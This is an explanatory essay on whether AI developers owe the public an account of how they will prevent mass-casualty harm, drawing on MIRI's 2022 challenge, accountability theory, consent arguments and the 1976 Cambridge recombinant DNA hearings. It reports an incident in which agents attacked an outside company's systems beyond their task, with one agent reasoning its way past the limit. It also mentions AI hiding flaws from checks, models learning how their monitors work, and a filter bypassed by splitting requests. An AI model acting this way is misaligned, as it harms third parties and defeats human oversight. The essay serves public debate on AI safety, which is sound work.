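# Should AI developers say publicly how their systems will avoid killing people? Answering, declining and being held to account

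## The question put to AI developers and the ways of responding to it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Leaders of such companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could kill very large numbers of people, but they keep building it because they also expect great benefits from it. This raises the question of how their systems will avoid killing people.

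The question usually combines three others. Does the company have a plan? What is the plan (which dangers will the company test for, which results would make it stop, and who decides)? And why should anyone believe that the plan will work? A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A company may have a detailed plan and keep it secret, or publish one with little evidence that it will work. It may have excellent evidence for one safeguard and no plan for the other dangers. A spokesperson who replies that the company "has a safety framework" has answered only the first question.

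### Two routes to mass harm

An AI system could contribute to mass death in two main ways. In misuse, a person who wants to kill uses the system as a tool. In loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot stop or correct them.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described how people could misuse AI to kill. He argued that the wish to commit mass murder and the skill to do it seldom meet in one person. Someone with a doctorate in virology may have the skill but is unlikely to want to use it that way, while a disturbed loner may have the motive but not the skill or discipline. A model that can coach anyone through expert work would close that gap. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* reports that Amodei recalled Aum Shinrikyo, the religious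 movement that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people, and suggested that AI could put such attacks, or deadlier ones, within far more people's reach.

Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became possible. But because small chances add up over millions of people and a few years, Amodei saw a serious risk of a major biological attack, "with casualties potentially in the millions or more", in a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). As a hypothetical example, if one user in 100 million attempted an attack each year, a billion users would produce ten attempts a year. Amodei also warned readers of the essay against treating any of the dangers it describes as certain, or even likely.

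Loss of control has a less familiar mechanism, but an incident in July 2026 gave a small example. OpenAI had set a group of agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, to solve a coding test. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the agents instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators later read the reasoning one agent wrote as it worked. The agent described the attack as outside the intended scope, then gave two reasons for continuing: the task was impossible, and other agents were already carrying out the attack.

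Nobody was hurt and the damage was slight. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for its limits could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei estimates that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei expects the harm to grow as AI becomes more powerful, but going from financial damage to mass death is still an extrapolation. Amodei also runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though he admits to similar, milder incidents there. Misuse therefore has the clearer path to large numbers of deaths, while the evidence for loss of control includes a small incident that has already happened.

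OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* acknowledges both dangers. It mentions malicious individuals who could harm thousands or millions of people, and adds that some risks do not begin with malicious humans. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) should become relative to people. Someone who asks these companies how they will avoid killing people is therefore asking about a danger the companies themselves have described.

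### The challenge of December 2022

An early, pointed version of the question came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe. MIRI is not a neutral party, since it says in *The Problem* that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. In December 2022 its employee Rob Bensinger wrote up a message from two senior colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and posted it on two discussion sites as *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

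The message began by praising OpenAI for publishing a blog post in August of that year on its approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. OpenAI planned to train models on human feedback, then train models to help people check the work of other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares thought this was the wrong approach, which they summed up as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they considered it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had said what it was.

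They then asked Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same by coming up with a plan, writing it down, and announcing it as the organization's current plan for alignment. The plan could branch wherever the company expected to learn something important later. The companies could also keep sensitive parts vague, and Bensinger gave two reasons for doing so: part of a plan might depend on insights that would help others build more powerful AI, or it might contain a good but strange idea that a short public document would explain badly, turning readers against it. But a statement that the company would first work out how to build AGI and then be especially conscientious about safety was too vague to count.

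The sharpest part of the message was Yudkowsky's guess that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a secret plan, better or worse than OpenAI's, and that "they don't have a plan at all". In a footnote, Soares guessed more mildly that individuals at the two companies might have different plans, or parts of plans, that the organization had never agreed on. He also acknowledged there that MIRI had shown no draft to any of the three companies and that its information might be wrong or out of date.

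MIRI wanted companies to write their plans down, even though it did not expect events to follow any plan. It argued that writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice if two of them conflict. When new evidence overturns an assumption, the company can also see which other decisions depended on it. Publishing the plan adds outside debate, and perhaps some competition among companies to have the most sensible plan.

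Replies on LessWrong support part of this. MIRI had invited readers to criticize OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares published their own views, and one respondent examined the plan's unstated assumptions. For instance, OpenAI seemed to assume that it could hold back work on its next model until it had aligned the current one, but it named no procedure for doing so. The respondent also asked who at OpenAI endorsed the plan, suspecting that only the alignment team did, and concluded that OpenAI had a plan for finding a plan. A member of the alignment team thanked the critics and asked for more criticism. This exchange was possible only because the plan was public, though the team member's thanks do not show that OpenAI changed its plan in response.

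Another reader asked about MIRI's own plan for solving alignment. MIRI replied that "we don't currently have one" and argued that a plan is crucial for organizations trying to build AGI, which MIRI was not doing.

On the other site, the Effective Altruism Forum, the main complaint, about both manners and accuracy, was that MIRI had not sent the companies a draft. One commenter answered that many critics would never publish if they had to consult their targets first, and that in this commenter's experience the expectation had already doubled or tripled the effort of writing about organizations. Bensinger agreed, and preferred that MIRI make its mistakes in public, where others could correct them. An objector still disagreed, because MIRI's staff were well known and were paid for this work, so an email would have taken them little effort, and readers would take their claims seriously even if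 the claims were flawed. The objector would have been very surprised to learn that the two companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised to learn that they had no agreed document.

The objection holds against Yudkowsky's guess but not against the request. A company knows whether it has a private plan and outsiders do not, so asking first might have settled that question. But even if Anthropic and DeepMind had each produced an excellent internal document, the public would still not have seen it, and the reasons for publishing would have stood. Bensinger offered to edit the post and to publicize any reply that proved MIRI wrong. Altman later did the consulting himself. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* records that its author saw a draft of OpenAI's next statement before publication and commented on it.

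Both companies published statements soon afterwards. A comment under the LessWrong copy of the challenge lists one from DeepMind dated 7 March 2023 and one from Anthropic dated 8 March 2022, though the second year appears to be a mistake for 2023. The timing does not show that MIRI's request caused either statement.

### From publishing a plan to being accountable for it

MIRI asked for publication and debate. Many people who put the question to developers want something stronger, which they call accountability. The term is loose, but Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

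Each part of the definition excludes something that often passes for accountability. A company that releases a safety document whenever it likes, to nobody in particular, is being transparent. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because it does not guarantee that any specific forum will examine what the actor has disclosed. A company that publishes but takes no questions also falls short, because the forum must be able to question it. The actor must also face possible consequences, even if nobody ever imposes a penalty. If the forum can do nothing about a bad answer, the actor is only supplying information. Besides fines, bad publicity can count as a consequence, and so can another body's power to act on what the forum finds.

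Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, and the definition has to be stretched somewhat to cover an AI company. One difficulty is that the forum would be the public, which, unlike a court or an inspector, is not a definite body with definite powers. Bovens doubts that an agency answering to citizens at large is always fully accountable, since the power to judge and penalize is often missing. The 2022 challenge, for example, had actors, questions and plenty of judgment, but the forum was whoever happened to be reading, and nothing obliged the companies to reply. Whether they had a moral duty to reply is a separate question.

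Another difficulty is that Bovens's accountability has the actor explain what it has already done, while "How will your system avoid killing people?" is about the future. Where the feared outcome is mass death, an explanation afterwards comes too late. The definition leaves some room for explanations given in advance. Bovens notes that a parliamentary committee may require ministers to justify their position before they leave for a European meeting, and may make them change it if the justification fails. A developer that must defend its plan before it trains or releases a model is in much the same position, because it is accounting for preparation it has already done.

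### A scale of responses

A company asked the question has many options between telling everything and lying. This section compares them using an imaginary company, Brackwater AI, which has a new model and a filter meant to block requests for help making a deadly virus. The filter stopped all 500 requests in a standard test. Brackwater then hired testers to get past it, and they succeeded in 6 of 100 attempts, each time by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. The company has no fix yet and has decided not to release the model until it finds one. A journalist asks how Brackwater will keep the model from helping a mass murderer.

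| Response | What Brackwater says | What the journalist has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "The filter stopped all 500 standard requests, testers beat it 6 times in 100 by splitting requests up, and we won't release the model until we can stop that." | The plan, and the evidence for and against it |
| Partial answer with marked gaps | "Testers beat our filter 6 times in 100; we are leaving out how, because the trick still works." | Part of the answer, and the place where the rest is missing |
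| "We do not know yet" | "We don't yet know how to make this model safe against a determined user." | The knowledge that the plan is unfinished |
| Open refusal | "We will not discuss our safeguards against biological misuse." | No answer, and the knowledge that there is none |
| Evasion | "Safety is at the heart of our work, and we employ outstanding biologists." | No answer, and perhaps the feeling of having had one |
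| Paltering | "Our filter stopped every one of the 500 dangerous requests in the standard test." | A true fact and a false picture |
| Lie | "Nobody has ever got past our filter." | A false belief |

The important dividing line on this scale is between open refusal and evasion. As responses move down the scale to open refusal, the journalist learns less but still knows what is missing, and can press further, ask someone else, or draw conclusions from the silence. Evasion hides the fact that the company has not answered. Paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, gives the journalist a wrong answer. Lying does the same with a statement that the speaker believes to be false.

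The responses above the break are ordered by how much the journalist learns about safeguards, not by the companies' merit. A company that has no plan and says so has disclosed everything it can. MIRI's reply about its own plan belongs under "we do not know yet". MIRI wanted Anthropic and DeepMind to give a partial answer with the gaps marked.

The wording alone does not always show how to classify a response. Brackwater's sentence about its biologists is an evasion if the journalist merely fails to notice that the question was not answered, but it is paltering if Brackwater chose it so that the journalist would conclude that the filter holds. Complete silence is even harder to classify. It works much like a refusal if the company has clearly received the question, but it means very little if the company may never have seen it, which is one practical reason for a critic to send the email first.

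## Deciding whether the public is owed an answer

People don't think less of a soft-drink maker for ignoring questions about its recipe. If frontier developers owe the public an answer about mass death, something about their position must create that duty. Critics of the companies point to four things: the people at risk never agreed to it, the developers themselves call the danger real, mistakes are easier to miss when work is secret, and a few executives hold power with little to restrain them besides their own character. These reasons support duties that differ in how demanding they are and sometimes in whom they are owed to.

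### Risk without consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver asks the family in the back seat whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release OpenAI's model GPT-5, and points out that the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people who would be put at risk.

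As an argument for a duty to answer, the comparison comes to this:

1. Anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk of death needs their consent, or something that can stand in for it.
2. Frontier developers expose everybody to such a risk and have asked almost nobody.
3. People cannot consent to a risk without knowing how large it is and what the developer is doing about it.
4. So developers owe the people they expose an account of the danger and of their precautions.

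Häggström draws a stronger conclusion, that it is wrong to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not kill everyone. Someone who disagrees, and thinks the companies are right to continue, can still think they owe people an explanation.

Taken literally, the first premise forbids almost everything. Häggström concedes that even crossing a street carries a tiny chance of causing a global catastrophe, and nobody seeks consent for that. The premise must therefore apply only above some level of risk, and people disagree widely about the level. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2 percent chance of human extinction from continued AI development, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths,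 but doubts that such a calculation can settle the matter alone. A limit that applies to each release separately also lets the total risk accumulate. If every new model carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which drops below one half at the 35th release. Because people disagree so much about what is tolerable, a developer that quietly applies its own limit is deciding for everyone else.

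Häggström lists three differences between Altman and the driver and thinks they all make Altman's position worse. Two clearly do. Nobody can estimate the AI risk reliably, while the passengers know their odds, and Altman asked few people or none. The third, the difference in stakes, is less clear. Far more lives are in danger, but the possible benefits are far greater than five minutes, and many of the people at risk would share in them. Those benefits might justify taking some risk, but not keeping people ignorant, since people need the facts to judge whether the benefits are worth the risk.

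Consent causes the most trouble. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient may refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Häggström discusses, argues that extending this right to large engineering projects would let any affected person stop them, and that an arrangement without the right to refuse shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström accepts this and falls back on collective consent, which people would give through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. This is weaker than the medical requirement but still enough for the argument, since voters can hardly understand the issue if the people who know most about it keep quiet. It also means that the developer must answer the public as a whole rather than each person separately. But no electorate covers the whole world, and most of the people at risk have no vote in the country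 where the best-known developers are based.

### The developers' own warnings

AI developers cannot fairly wait for critics to show that their product is dangerous, as a furniture maker can, because they have already said that it might be. Häggström recalls that in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Both signed a public statement on extinction risk that May, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. People who carry on with work they believe may kill others presumably have a reason for thinking this acceptable, and those who might die have a strong claim to hear it. Häggström also puts the burden of proof on developers, who in his view should show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

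A duty to explain any danger a company admits could hurt honest companies. Suppose one developer announces a 10 percent chance that its technology will kill over a billion people, while a rival dismisses such talk as fearmongering. Customers may prefer the rival, and regulators may go after the company that admitted the danger. Other companies will learn that the easiest way to avoid the duty is to say nothing.

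The penalty for candour may be small. Amodei gave those odds in public and Anthropic has not visibly suffered for it, though a remark in an interview may worry a corporate customer less than the same number on the company's own website. Companies could also publish their estimates on the same day, if competition law allowed it. A better reply is that the duty to answer comes from the risk, and a company's admission only makes that risk easier to prove. A rival that builds similar systems exposes the same people. If it thinks the danger is imaginary, it still owes them its reasons, and giving those would satisfy the duty. Candid companies may still lose business, which is a good reason to adopt a rule that binds every developer rather than let them all stay silent.

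Some developers justify building a dangerous technology by saying that others will build it anyway, perhaps less carefully. A company that relies on this argument should say which circumstances justify its work and what would make it stop. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, similarly argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that anyone who joins a race because a rival's victory would be worse should write down the conditions for leaving it and have a real plan to do so.

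### What secrecy does to mistakes and to power

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against training AGI in secret in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they tell the public. Once a company has AGI, he expects its leaders to keep it secret for longer, out of fear of rivals, a public backlash or a government shutdown, while they use it to build more capable systems. A few dozen people would have to find out whether the system was trustworthy, and an even smaller group would decide which of their worries to take seriously. This case for openness doesn't depend on consent or on anything developers have admitted.

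People would notice and fix many of the mistakes in such a project. Kokotajlo worries about mistakes that the AI system itself tries to hide. A hurried project is likely to have a few of these, and one could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even if the checks succeed, the same small group ends up controlling an extremely powerful technology and could use it to take over the government.

Kokotajlo therefore wants developers to publish what their best internal systems can do and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those systems. He also wants developers to publish a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The public and employees could comment on it, and employees would not have to clear their comments first. The model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the system, would stay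 secret.

Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. The range is a guess, and extra readers help only if some of them can find faults that insiders miss. The LessWrong criticism of OpenAI's 2022 plan suggests that they can, at least when the fault is in the reasoning. Reading a document could not have revealed a hidden fault in the model itself, which is presumably why Kokotajlo also asks for access.

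Insiders catch errors too. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, left open whether the company would release a system it had rated "Critical", the level at which a model could endanger humanity as a whole. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk. No outsider had to know about the gap for OpenAI to close it. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and many or all of the people who had objected later left the company, so whether anyone would object next time depended on who still worked there.

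Kokotajlo used to oppose openness, thinking that announcements would make rivals race harder, but now supports it, believing that rivals are already going about as fast as they can and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If rivals could go faster, the case for openness is weaker, and Kokotajlo admits to not being confident about it.

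A reader who commented on the forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected to its argument about power. If developers told the president, the reader argued, control would pass to the president. If they told everyone, either the government would step in or a badly broken public process would follow, because nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of a whole population. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that publicity alone will spread power, and for Häggström's idea of collective consent. But it is a weak argument for secrecy, because a secret project leaves power with the developers, or with the developers and the White House.

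### Who must answer, and to whom

The companies can say that they already engage with their critics, since their safety researchers publish papers, post on forums and reply to objections. Some critics want more. They say a chief executive who is getting rich by building something that might kill everyone should debate a serious opponent in public at least once, on why the company is doing this and whether it will turn out well. They consider this a very low minimum. The opponent might be Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, or another expert who thinks the work should stop.

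Defenders of the companies consider a public answer unnecessary. They argue that if a researcher has already refuted an objection, the chief executive doesn't strengthen the refutation by repeating it. They also argue that executives have the best possible incentive to be careful, because if AI killed everyone, they and their families would die too.

A researcher usually can't stop a release, so the people at risk have reason to question the person who can, even though a speaker's rank doesn't improve an argument. The shared danger would restrain an executive who saw it clearly, but someone with glory and billions of dollars to gain has strong motives not to see it, and can always take comfort in the thought that a rival would do worse. Politicians quite often back policies that hurt themselves and their families while believing that they are doing good. A check on power has to work when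 the powerful person is mistaken or dishonest. Saunders makes it a principle never to give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.

A single debate would still be a weak check. In Bovens's terms, it would provide explanation and questioning but hardly any consequences, and it would favour quick speakers. The questioning would be an advantage over an essay, even one as long and frank as Amodei's, because the writer of an essay chooses which objections to answer.

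A company may also say that it owes an answer to the government rather than the public. Governments can keep secrets, employ experts and order a company to stop. Saunders wants developers to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and would require a very strong justification for withholding information from a legislature. But Saunders would ideally also involve people outside the United States and find out directly what the public thinks, because governments may not represent the public's views on a matter it has never debated. Governments also have their own uses for powerful AI. Kokotajlo imagines a president who, once the company has briefed him, treats the first whistleblower as a traitor. Citizens who don't know what the company told the government cannot judge whether the government responded sensibly. A confidential briefing is the right place for details that would be dangerous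 to publish, but it can't replace a public account of the main dangers, the precautions, and who decides.

### When nobody has a full plan

The public may be asking for an answer that doesn't exist. Saunders says nobody currently knows how to control systems smarter than their supervisors, and a company cannot owe the public a solution it doesn't have.

This means the company has no duty to produce a complete plan, but it still has a duty to say how far the plan has got, because it does have that information. The most important thing the public could learn may be that part of the plan is missing. A passenger deciding whether to let the driver jump would want to know that the driver had never worked out how. A general admission of ignorance also gives an attacker or a competitor very little to use. So if the company does not know yet, and people would otherwise assume that somebody has the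 problem under control, it ought to say so without waiting to be asked.

Saying "we do not know" does not settle whether the company may carry on. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström quotes this passage and compares it to a similar caveat in a 1946 report by physicists on whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere alight. In Häggström's view, those in charge of the first atomic test in 1945 and those in charge of GPT-4 both went ahead with the question still open. Saunders thinks nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit and an independent review of the case. Saunders ranks a safety argument that no outsider has examined above only "vibes" as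 evidence. By that standard, a company that honestly says it does not know gives people a reason to stop it, which makes a vaguer answer tempting.

### Whether laypeople can judge the answer: Cambridge, 1976

The remaining objection is that a public answer is wasted on people who cannot evaluate it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, tested this fifty years ago.

The subject was recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, often to grow them inside bacteria. Biologists themselves raised the alarm, and in 1974 many of them agreed to postpone some of the riskier experiments. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss the conditions under which the work should continue. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how tightly they contained organisms.

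Harvard was by then planning a P3 laboratory in the middle of the city. According to the historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), it had told residents through a brief notice in a local newspaper's classified advertisements. The notice announced a meeting on plans to "renovate" some space and did not mention recombinant DNA.

The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from another newspaper and called hearings for 23 June and 7 July. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that he opened by telling Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning its technical abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. His own questions required no knowledge of biology. *From Controversy to Cure* quotes him asking, "Do scientists ever exercise poor judgment? Do they ever have accidents?" He also asked whether the work would be safer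 in a P4 laboratory, somewhere nobody lived, and brought up the sewers, which overflowed into the Charles River. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health to imagine the laboratory in his own town of Brookline, the dean admitted to some sympathy with Vellucci's position.

Paul Berg (1976), a Stanford biochemist, also wrote to the council. He said he felt obliged to comment because he had pioneered the method and been among the first to express concern about it. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who wanted a national halt, complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that the hearings were unfair because Harvard had arranged the list of speakers for both sides.

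Vellucci wanted a two-year moratorium, but the council voted 5 to 4 for three months. Science for the People wrote at the time that the halt covered only experiments needing P3 or P4 containment, and other reports from the period fit that account, though Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council later added three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and then another thirty days, according to Joseph Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. The halt lasted about seven months.

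Meanwhile a citizens' board studied the question. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained that he had picked residents from different walks of life. He had decided against a mixture of supporters and opponents because he thought they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members, and against a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists and most of them already had a fixed opinion. The members included a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and a Catholic sister who was secretary to a hospital's board. Another was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, and Scheffler notes that the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, also a member, was aligned with Science for the People. The board could hire scientific consultants, and could ask for laboratory designs and for reports from the two universities' safety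 committees. It worked rather like a court, and wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt that the research was safe for the city.

In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead, under stricter conditions than the NIH's. P3 experiments would have to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Institutions would have to train their staff, test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, monitor workers for escaped bacteria, and include a community member with no ties to the institution on their safety committees. Dalton found that George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who favoured it, both admired the board's work. Meselson's only reservation was that the rules for P3 laboratories would have been safe enough for P4.

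On 7 February the council made the recommendations law by nine votes to none. The Harvard Crimson reported in *DNA Is Here to Stay* that even Vellucci voted in favour after his proposed ban failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also created a city committee to review proposals and visit laboratories, banned the most hazardous experiments, and allowed fines of $200 a day and closure.

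The rules hindered some scientists. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that they forbade experiments that the NIH allowed, and Walter Gilbert of Harvard, fearing delay, took important gene-cloning work to a British laboratory. But the rules did not drive the science out of Cambridge. When Biogen, a company that Gilbert had helped to found, looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge partly because the city had already been through a dispute that other towns had yet to face. Biogen also helped to revive the ordinance, which the city had accidentally repealed. The Genetics Institute, another new company, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. Residents there were not reassured when its co-founder offered to swallow anything the laboratory made, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge.

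In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, the kind of accident Vellucci had asked about six years earlier. Biogen said the organism was not dangerous, but its president still had to answer to city officials. The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. Scheffler partly credits stable local rules, though Biogen also badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) reports that residents feel protected by the process, though this is the city government's own account. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still bans work at the highest containment level and gives laboratories thirty days to report significant accidents.

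### How far the precedent reaches

Few of the board's members could have done the experiments themselves, but in about five months they learned enough to see where they wanted more protection, and experts who disagreed with each other respected the result. The board had consultants, documents and time, which newspaper readers don't have. Cambridge is therefore good evidence that laypeople can judge a technical answer with those resources, but weaker evidence about the public at large.

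Much of the situation resembles the one in AI. Experts disagreed about a danger that some of them had announced, the institutions assessing the risk also wanted to do the research, and scientists feared falling behind rivals elsewhere. The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee even raised the possibility of worldwide harm, asking why anyone should talk just about Cambridge when an escaped organism could be a matter for the world, but the city still claimed a say.

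But Cambridge had legal authority over a building within its borders, and could close it. No city has that authority over a model with users in every country. The board also began with detailed federal guidelines and physical barriers that an engineer could inspect, whereas a developer that does not yet know how to control its future systems can give a panel much less to examine. Many biologists later concluded that the hazard was smaller than people had feared. The Cambridge case therefore shows that a lay board can let fairly safe work go ahead under sensible rules, but not whether it would have recognised work that was likely to end in catastrophe.

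### How strong the duty is, and who can claim it

The duty to answer is stronger the more people could die, and stronger still if the harm would be permanent and nobody can opt out of the risk. Timing also matters. In the summer of 1976 Harvard's answers could still affect what it was allowed to do in its new laboratory, and a developer's answers are most useful before it trains or releases a model. The duty is weaker if the risk is an everyday one, or if an independent body with the power to intervene has already examined the evidence and published its findings. A developer can be justified in leaving out a detail that would help someone do harm, but seldom in withholding the whole answer. The prospect of losing sales hardly weakens the duty, because people's lives are at risk.

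A developer owes the answer to everyone it puts at risk, including people in countries whose governments it never briefs. It doesn't owe every journalist or forum user a personal reply. One public account can be enough if it comes from someone with authority over the decision, people can question it, and the company corrects it when the facts change. Legislatures and regulators can claim more detail because they can act on it.

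## Deciding what may be withheld

A developer that owes the public an answer may still have good reasons to leave things out of it. The information might be dangerous, help competitors or thieves, or invade someone's privacy, or the law might forbid publishing it. Each of these reasons justifies withholding only the information that would do the harm, and only from people who might cause it. If a safeguard has a flaw, for example, the developer has good reason to keep the method of attack from strangers, but not from a government tester, and rarely has good reason to hide that the flaw exists.

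### Dangerous information

The most general reason for secrecy is that spreading true information can cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this risk an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) and distinguished many kinds. A data hazard comes from detailed facts, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the thought that nuclear fission could power a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an idea that is already public, which saves an attacker the work of picking it out from many useless ones.

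Brackwater, the imaginary company whose filter failed 6 times in 100 when tested, has information of all three kinds. The exact wording of the successful requests is a data hazard. The trick of splitting a request into harmless-looking parts is an idea hazard. Brackwater hasn't released its own model, but the trick may work on a rival's model that is already on sale. The failure rate is at most an attention hazard. The public mostly needs the failure rate, because people can judge whether the filter is good enough without seeing the requests. Brackwater can therefore withhold the requests, and perhaps the trick, and still give a useful answer.

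Secrecy can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

Bostrom's list also includes embarrassment, the loss of intellectual property and the strengthening of a competitor. He was listing ways true information can hurt somebody and did not try to decide which ones justify secrecy. A company may be right to call a bad test result an information hazard and still have no good reason to hide it.

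### Rivals, thieves and lawyers

Developers also worry about helping rivals and covert projects, which try to build powerful AI in secret, perhaps in breach of a law or treaty. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if the leading project publishes its source code and science, others catch up, and the leader has less time for precautions that slow it down. In a close enough race, any project that takes such precautions loses. Bostrom expected most openness to do good in the short term, but thought that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the arrival of advanced AI more dangerous. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for people alive now and for future generations.

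On this view, fear of helping rivals can justify secrecy about how a company makes its models more capable, but not about how it will keep them safe. But the two sometimes overlap. Training on human feedback, which OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan relied on, also made chatbots much more useful.

Security is a stronger reason, since knowing how a company guards its model weights makes them easier to steal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) distinguishes alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour, from safeguards, which catch violations by hostile users or misaligned models. A description of a training method seldom reveals a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but details of a monitoring system can, and the attacker might be an AI model that has learned how its monitors work. But security doesn't justify hiding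 how well a safeguard performs. Cryptographers have long held that a good system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The public has good reason to want to know if an AI safeguard works only while its design is secret.

A company can withhold training recipes, data and product plans as trade secrets, which may have cost it billions of dollars. That reason hardly applies to safety test results or to who can stop a release, because competitors would gain little from knowing them. Privacy protects the names of users, testers and junior staff, but not those of the executives who make the decision. Publishing a test's exact questions can ruin it, because later models may be trained on them, but a company can still say what the test measures and how the model scored.

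Export controls, secrecy laws and contracts can forbid a company to publish something, though it can usually say that a legal restriction applies. Contracts deserve more suspicion than laws, because the company agreed to them and could have asked for an exception for safety information. A company may also want to withhold a document that it is free to publish, because it fears the document will help people sue it. If the document shows that the company knew about a danger, the people in danger have a particularly strong claim to see it.

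Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is withholding details for security or to protect its reputation. Disclosing a weak safeguard is dangerous and embarrassing, so a company can honestly cite security while also protecting its reputation. One way to check is to see whether it publishes the same kind of detail about safeguards that work well.

### MIRI's private research

MIRI asked Anthropic and DeepMind for public plans in 2022. In November 2018, Nate Soares, then its executive director, had announced that MIRI would keep most of its own new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety. Most researchers publish unless they have a reason not to.

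Soares worried that MIRI's research into the basic workings of intelligent agents might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He also thought that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether every idea was safe to share.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that the new research had made less progress than its leaders had hoped, and said it was looking for another strategy. By early 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

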